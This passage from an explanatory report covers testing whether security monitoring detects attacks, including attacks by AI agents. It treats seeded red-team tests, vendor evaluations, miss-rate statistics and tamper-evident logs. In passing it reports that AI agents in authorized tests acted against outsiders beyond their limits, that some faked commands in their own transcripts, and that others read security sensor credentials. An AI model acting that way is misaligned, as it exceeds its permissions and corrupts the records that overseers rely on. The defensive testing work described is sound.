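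So the actions software takes alone should be narrow and easy to undo. Disabling a credential is better than deleting it, and disconnecting a machine from the network is better than shutting it down, which would erase its memory. For larger actions, OpenAI's new 30-minute rule is a reasonable compromise, because people still get a chance to dismiss a false alarm first. Lee's post-mortem also recommends deciding in advance who may shut an agent down, so nobody has to seek permission during an attack.

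Closing an alert is an automatic response too, even if it changes nothing in the company's systems. Pandey and Bhujang would not let a model recommend doing nothing unless software can check the evidence for it. If the company with 50 harmless bursts of activity a day applied that rule to every alert, it would have to send most of its 18,250 yearly alarms to people again. Instead, it could let the model close alerts about those bursts and send a person every alert about a decoy or an unusual read of a secret, whatever the model concludes.

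## How can a defender show that an attack would be seen?

A company can turn on its logs, write good rules and have a model triage the alerts, and still not know whether these defenses would work together during an attack. In July, OpenAI's agents got past a package server that the company had just repaired. An authorized attack on the server might have exposed the remaining hole before the agents got through.

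### Seven kinds of evidence

The table ranks the kinds of evidence a company might offer, from weakest to strongest, by how much of the path from action to response each kind tests in the company's own systems.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| List of products bought | The company owns tools that could detect an attack | Whether anyone configured them or reads their alerts |
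| Inventory of logs switched on | The listed systems can record an action | Every later step, and any system missing from the list |
| Rules mapped to known techniques | Someone wrote a rule for one form of each technique | Whether the rule works, and other forms of the technique |
| Vendor evaluation | A product can detect a particular attacker in a laboratory | The customer's own logs, settings, false alarms and staff |
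| Replayed events | The company's rules and triage recognize a past attack | Whether the records would arrive, and new attacks |
| Seeded test by people | Whether all seven steps worked on the paths they tried | Other paths, other times and attacks at machine speed |
| Seeded test by AI agents | The same, over many more runs and at an agent's speed | Attackers who behave differently from the tester |

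A detection product helps only if someone sets it up and reads its alerts. In a test published in August 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA attacked two consenting organizations with similar methods. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that one never responded. That organization had several security teams with different detection products, and none could see what the others saw, according to *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026).

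An inventory of logs is more useful, because a log that is switched off never records an attack. But an inventory can list logs as switched on even when an organization does not collect, keep or analyze them effectively, a problem CISA (2024) found in an earlier test of a federal agency. It also goes out of date whenever a developer creates a storage bucket and forgets to add it.

Many companies compare their rules with MITRE's catalog of attack techniques and mark each technique they cover. Help Net Security's *338 million attack simulations reveal the state of enterprise defense* (2026) shows why these marks can mislead. It reports on simulations that Picus Labs ran in live systems in the first half of 2026. Security controls blocked Mimikatz, a tool that steals Windows credentials, 94% of the time when it read the memory of the process that handles logins, 17% when it used other memory,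 and 3% when it read the registry, where Windows keeps settings. A company that had marked "credential theft" as covered would have been right only about the first, well-known method. These figures count blocked attacks, not alerts, and come from a company whose business is attack simulation, but CISA's earlier test supports the same conclusion. The tested agency's reliance on known signs of attack made other techniques harder to detect.

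To replay an attack, a company runs the records of a past intrusion through its current rules and triage. It can do this with little effort after every change, so replay is a good way to catch a rule that someone has broken by accident. The weakness is that whoever builds the rules usually knows the attack already, as OpenAI did when it tried its newer safeguards on the Hugging Face transcripts. Replay also uses only existing records, so it can't reveal that a log was off.

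### What vendor evaluations measure

MITRE runs the best-known evaluations of vendors' security products. Its staff imitate a real group's methods step by step against each product and publish what the product detected. According to MITRE (2025), the December 2025 results are the first to include attacks on cloud infrastructure. One scenario imitated Scattered Spider, a criminal group that deceives employees, gets around multi-factor login and moves quickly through cloud systems. The other imitated Mustang Panda, a Chinese state espionage group.

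SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* reports that eleven companies took part and several claimed 100% detection. MITRE gives no scores or rankings. *EDR und XDR*, in the German magazine IT-Administrator, explains that MITRE publishes raw counts for each attack step, and that others, mostly the vendors, turn them into percentages. In the 2021 round, one step could produce several detections, so a careless calculation gave more than 100%.

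The magazine compares the evaluation to an open-book exam. MITRE names the attacker months ahead, and vendors configure their products for that scenario. They may also change settings during the run, as long as MITRE marks the change. A detection that appears only after a change shows that the vendor can detect an attack it already knows about. That is useful, but a customer facing an unfamiliar intruder needs to know what the product detects without adjustments.

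Even with this preparation, the products had gaps. MITRE included devices without monitoring software, as contractors' laptops often are, and Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that these were a blind spot for many vendors. Detection speed also matters. Field Effect (2026), a security company taking part in the 2026 round, says that in 2024 it detected every attack step, with a mean time of 11 minutes. In the AWS attack of November 2025, the intruder had administrator access after eight minutes.

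Fewer vendors now take part in MITRE's test. Poireault (2026), in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, counts 30 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, when Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew. MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, conceded that the team may have made the test too hard. SE Labs, a British laboratory, expects to publish results from a rival program in January 2027. That program follows each attack to its end, so buyers can tell whether a product interrupted the attacker or raised an alert while the attacker carried on.

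Missing names are a problem in other tests as well. AV-Comparatives (2026) usefully separates immediate alerts from records that an analyst would have to search for, but it lists only the nine products that passed. A buyer whose product isn't listed can't tell whether it failed or was never entered.

### One set of methods, two organizations

A seeded test is a real but authorized attack, recorded independently and carried out without warning the people who watch for attacks. CISA's 2026 test is the most informative public example because the agency used comparable methods against its two targets.

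The first target was a government organization. CISA's attackers found a web application that still had its default password and used it to send emails from a trusted internal address. They got into four workstations, took control of the organization's Windows network, reached all their target business systems, and moved into its cloud accounts. Then they read the security team's email to find out whether anyone had noticed.

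The organization's tools raised alerts on the attackers' activity, but nobody recognized the attack. The tools rated the activity low or medium, and thousands of false positives, some rated higher, filled the queue. Staff looked at one set of real alerts but closed it as a false positive because they couldn't work out who owned the server or what it was for. Paganini adds that the analysts had no written procedure for escalating an alert, so they waited when they were unsure. This organization would have passed an inventory of its logs and probably a review of its rules.

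The second target was a water organization. Three employees clicked on a malicious link, and the security team isolated their workstations after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. A few people at the organization who knew about the test then gave the attackers access to another machine, as if the first attempt had gone unnoticed. From there they also took over the Windows network and reached the cloud, where they could read every employee's email from the public internet. Their cloud activity triggered alerts only after they were in. Defenders also caught them on a machine that led towards the industrial equipment, and isolated it.

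Starks's headline says that the water sector passed. The water-sector organization did much better than the government organization, but mainly at the workstations. Its team could isolate a laptop in two minutes but acted late in the cloud, which is more relevant to a cloud customer. CISA found that neither organization applied access conditions to the identities that programs use or had a process for revoking stolen session credentials.

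In an earlier, longer CISA test, nobody at the federal agency noticed the breach for five months, according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*.

### Designing a seeded test

A seeded test begins with written permission from someone with the authority to give it. The permission should name the accounts, the dates, any supplier whose systems the attack may touch, and the systems that are off limits. The company plants data it is willing to lose, such as a bucket of fake customer records, and gives the attacker credentials that expire. A few people inside the company, whom CISA calls trusted agents, know about the test and can stop it.

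Written limits are not enough for an AI agent. In 2026, agents that OpenAI and AISI were running in authorized tests acted against outsiders. The limits therefore have to be enforced by permissions and network controls that the agent can't change, and the people who know about the test should practice shutting the agent down before the first run.

Someone other than the attacker has to record every action and its exact time. With an AI agent, the company can route all commands and requests through a proxy, a program that passes them on and keeps a copy, and store the copies where neither the agent nor the defenders can alter them. The agent's own transcript isn't reliable, since some of OpenAI's agents faked commands in theirs. Comparing the independent record with the company's logs shows which actions the logs missed, which the company can't learn from the logs alone.

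The people who watch for attacks get no warning of a test. CISA uses its long-term tests to measure how long an intruder could stay in a network, and a team that expected an intruder would find one sooner. Responders who believe the attack is real may shut down a service or call the police, so the people who know about the test have to follow the response closely and reveal it before anyone does something that is hard to undo.

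Tests should start at random times throughout the week. A 40-hour working week covers 24% of the week, so about 23 of 30 randomly timed tests would begin outside those hours. A company that tests only in office hours would not learn whether it can detect attacks at other times, when Hugging Face's attackers did most of their damage.

The attacker should try several paths, such as a leaked key, a flaw in a public application and a supplier's identity, and at least one should be quiet. In Picus's tests of what an intruder can do inside a network, controls blocked 85% to 90% of attempts to run code on other machines or gain more rights, but only about 10% of attempts to map the network. If defenders stop the attack early, the insiders can let it resume from the next stage, as CISA did, so that the later stages are also tested.

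The company should also carry on with ordinary administrative work, or stage some, and count the false alarms. AV-Comparatives includes harmless activity of this kind in its test. Without that activity, a team could get a perfect score by isolating every machine.

Finally, the company scores each action at each of the seven steps. The table shows invented results for a test of the web shop that began at 02:00 on a Sunday.

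| Step | Attacker reads a stored secret | Attacker starts a program in a container | Attacker copies planted customer files |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recorded | 0 min | 0 min | Never |
| 2. Delivered | 5 min | 1 min | |
| 3. Matched by a rule | 9 min | 2 min | |
| 4. Correlated | 12 min | Never | |
| 5. Sent to the person on call | 13 min | Never, rated low | |
| 6. Read | 41 min | | |
| 7. Acted on | 58 min | | |

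*Minutes are counted from each action.*

A single verdict of "detected" or "missed" would not show that this company needs to turn on logging for file reads and raise the rating of the container alert. Faster logs for secret reads would help little, because 45 of the 58 minutes passed after the alert had gone to the person on call. Cyberbit (2026), which sells security training, saw a similar delay in more than 1,600 team exercises. The median time to detect an attack was 62 minutes, and the first response took another 71. Those teams presumably knew they were in an exercise, so a surprised team may well be slower.

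The company should set its deadlines before the test. If the attacker could have used the stolen password to copy the database within half an hour, a response after 58 minutes is a failure, even though all seven steps worked. The company should also record whether and when the responders realized that an AI agent was attacking them, but score this separately.

A test is useful only if someone fixes the problems it exposes. In CISA's earlier test, the attackers promptly told the insiders about the unpatched device they had used to get in, but the tested agency took more than two weeks to apply the patch.

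### Attacking yourself continuously

OpenAI drew a more ambitious lesson from the Hugging Face incident. It advises organizations to use their own attacking agents "continuously and autonomously" to try to break security invariants, meaning conditions that should always hold, such as "no dataset worker can read the cluster's secrets". OpenAI's reason is that live systems change all the time. An employee's mistake, or several harmless changes over a few weeks, can create a hole that an attacker's agents may find quickly. A yearly test would leave such a hole open for months.

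The advice is plausible, and AISI's *Zero Energy* results show that capable enough agents exist. But OpenAI presents it as a plan and gives no results. Its first assessments go through its existing security teams, and it describes continuous testing by agents as work still under way.

This advice is also mostly about prevention. If an agent fails to break an invariant, the company learns that a barrier held, but not whether anybody noticed the attempt. To find that out, it has to follow each attempt through the seven steps. Another part of OpenAI's plan comes closer to addressing detection. It includes tripwires, which are a form of decoy, and automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work.

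Constant testing can also teach responders to ignore attacks. If a company attacks itself every day and a real intruder comes once a year, 365 of every 366 attacks are tests, and an analyst who assumes each one is probably a test will almost always be right. OpenAI's responders made a similar judgment about the June port sweep. A company can avoid this by having analysts contain the activity before asking whether it is a test. As with any approved tool, the company should never exempt the tester's identities from its rules.

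A more basic objection is that defenders will tune their monitoring to their own tester. Vendors already do this for MITRE, and the Mimikatz figures show how good a defense can look against one version of an attack. One of the cloud alerts at CISA's water organization recognized AzureHound, a program that maps permissions in Microsoft's cloud, by the label it uses to identify itself. An attacker can quickly change that label, though the organization's other alert, on an unusual volume of requests, would still have worked.

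The objection is right about rules that recognize the tester, but the tests are still useful. A company can write its rules for outcome signals, which don't depend on the attacker's tools. It can also change the model and software that drive the tester, bring in outsiders from time to time, and keep some attacks hidden from the people who write the rules. Suppose it detects 28 of 30 familiar attacks and 12 of 20 new ones. The 60% rate on new attacks is a better guide to how it would do against an unfamiliar attacker, because the 93% rate on familiar ones measures how well it has learned its tester's habits.

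Irregular saw little progress in AI models' ability to evade detection, so a company that wants to know whether it would notice a patient, quiet intruder should probably still hire a person to play one.

### How many tests are enough?

Companies often measure the steps separately, because different teams run them. If each of seven steps works 95% of the time, those separate measurements show only that the overall rate is between 65% and 95%. It is 65% if no two steps ever fail on the same action, about 70% if they fail independently, as in the first section's example, and 95% if they always fail together.

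At the government organization, the failures were probably related, because the same flood of false alarms made it hard to correlate, escalate and read the real ones. Clustered failures raise the chain's average success rate above 70%, but they leave long stretches, such as a busy weekend, when almost no real alarms get through. If failures were independent, each step would have to work about 99.3% of the time for the whole chain to work 95% of the time. Testing the whole chain avoids these assumptions.

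A perfect score on such tests may not rule out a substantial miss rate. Suppose a company detects all 30 of its test attacks. If its true miss rate were *m*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *m*)^30. This is 5% when *m* is about 9.5%, so at 95% confidence the company can rule out only miss rates above roughly 10%. Dividing three by the number of tests gives a quick approximation of this limit.

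| Tests, all detected | Miss rate could still be as high as | Model cost at $168 a run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | $500 |
| 10 | 26% | $1,700 |
| 30 | 9.5% | $5,000 |
| 59 | 5% | $10,000 |
| 299 | 1% | $50,000 |

*Upper limits at 95% confidence. $168 is the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's hardened network, and the totals leave out the staff who supervise the tests.*

The water organization isolated all three workstations, but that result alone doesn't rule out that it would miss most such attacks. With no misses in 30 tests, the upper limit on the miss rate is 9.5%, and one miss would raise it to about 15%.

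The calculation treats each test as an independent random sample of the attacks the company might face. If the company runs six different attacks five times each, and each attack always gives the same result, it has only six tests, and the miss rate could be as high as 39%. Extra runs of the same attack help reveal failures that depend on the hour or on who is on call, but the company needs different attacks to learn whether it would detect unfamiliar attackers.

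### What a quiet month is worth

Most companies will never run 299 tests, and many rely on having noticed no attacks. How reassuring this should be depends on the detection rate.

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 5% chance of an intrusion in a given month, and 50 of them have one. If their monitoring detects 90% of intrusions, 45 companies find out and the other 955 detect nothing. Five of those 955 still have an intruder, so a month with no detections lowers a company's chance of having had an intrusion from 5% to about 0.5%.

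If the monitoring detects only 20% of intruders, ten companies find out and 990 have a quiet month. Forty of those 990, or about 4%, have an intruder, so a quiet month barely lowers the estimate from 5%. In general, if the chance of an intruder beforehand is *p* and the detection rate is *d*, the chance after a quiet month is *p*(1 − *d*)/(1 − *pd*).

The difference grows with time. If the months are independent, the chance that at least one intruder got in unseen during 12 quiet months is about 6% with the better monitoring and 39% with the worse, though the year would look equally uneventful to a manager at either company.

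Seeded tests let a company use one figure instead of the other. Thirty detections in 30 varied tests would support a detection rate of about 90%, at least against attackers like the tester. If half of the real intruders are quieter and the company detects only 20% of those, a month without alerts still leaves a 2.3% chance of an intrusion, more than four times the chance if it detected 90% of all intruders. Nobody knows what share of real attackers are quiet, because the known attacks are mostly the noisy ones.

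### Proving that something did not happen

After an incident, a company often has to answer a specific question, such as whether anyone read the customer files between Friday and Monday. If a search of the log finds nothing, nobody may have read them, the log may not have covered those files, a record may have been lost before it reached the log, or the intruder may have deleted it. Investigators can rarely tell from ordinary logs which of these happened.

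*Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a format that can exclude the last two explanations. It is designed for AI agents that run IT systems, but it would suit any investigator. The program that produces the records gives them consecutive numbers and groups them into batches. For each batch it computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character. Each batch contains the previous batch's hash, which links the batches in a chain, and the program signs each batch with a secret key.

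A collector checks every batch before storing it. If an intruder later edits a record, its hash no longer matches, and if they remove one from the middle, the numbering skips. Cutting off the end of the log would leave a shorter but valid-looking chain, so the collector regularly saves the latest number and hash elsewhere. Whenever someone searches the log, software first checks the whole period searched and labels it "complete", "truncated", "tampered" or "gap".

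He and Yu then prove that if the period is complete and an exact search finds no matching event, the trusted instruments observed and accepted no such event in that period. The signatures and hashes show that nobody altered a record, the numbering shows that none is missing, and the separate copy shows that nobody cut off the end, so the search covered every record.

He and Yu tested a prototype by tampering with stored logs 500 times, changing bits, dropping records and cutting off ends, and the software detected every case. They also asked it 60 times whether a healthy service had developed a fault while a neighboring one was failing, and it correctly certified each time that no fault had occurred. With ordinary logs, AI agents wrongly blamed the healthy service 26.7% of the time. In 30 trials where He and Yu made the network lose records, the software reported 28 gaps and two truncated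 logs, and never reported the period's logs as complete.

The 500 detections deserve more confidence than 500 successes of a rule would, because they follow from the mathematics unless the software has a bug. The comparison with ordinary logs is less certain because the agents ran on models from 2024, which current models far surpass, and the incidents were crashes and slow networks, not intrusions.

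The theorem covers only what the instruments monitor. If the web shop doesn't log file reads, a thief can copy everything while the log is complete and the search finds nothing. An intruder who controls the machine that writes the records, or steals its signing key, can also produce a valid chain of false records. This is realistic, since the agents that broke into OpenAI's systems on July 19 read the credentials for its security sensors. Records that the intruder deletes before the next separate copy is made can also vanish unnoticed. The overhead figures from He and Yu assume a copy every 1,024 records.

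Programs also have to adopt the format, and a cloud customer can't change how its provider writes the audit log. The customer could sign the provider's records when they arrive, but that protects them only from then on.

A customer can get some of the benefit today by running a small seeded test continuously. A scheduled program reads a dummy file once an hour, and another counts the reads in the log. If only 22 of a day's 24 reads appear, the log is losing records, and a search that finds no attack that day proves little. If all 24 appear, the logging worked for that file. An intruder who notices the dummy reads could leave those records alone and delete only the records of their own activity, so the test is better at detecting broken logging than tampering by a careful intruder.
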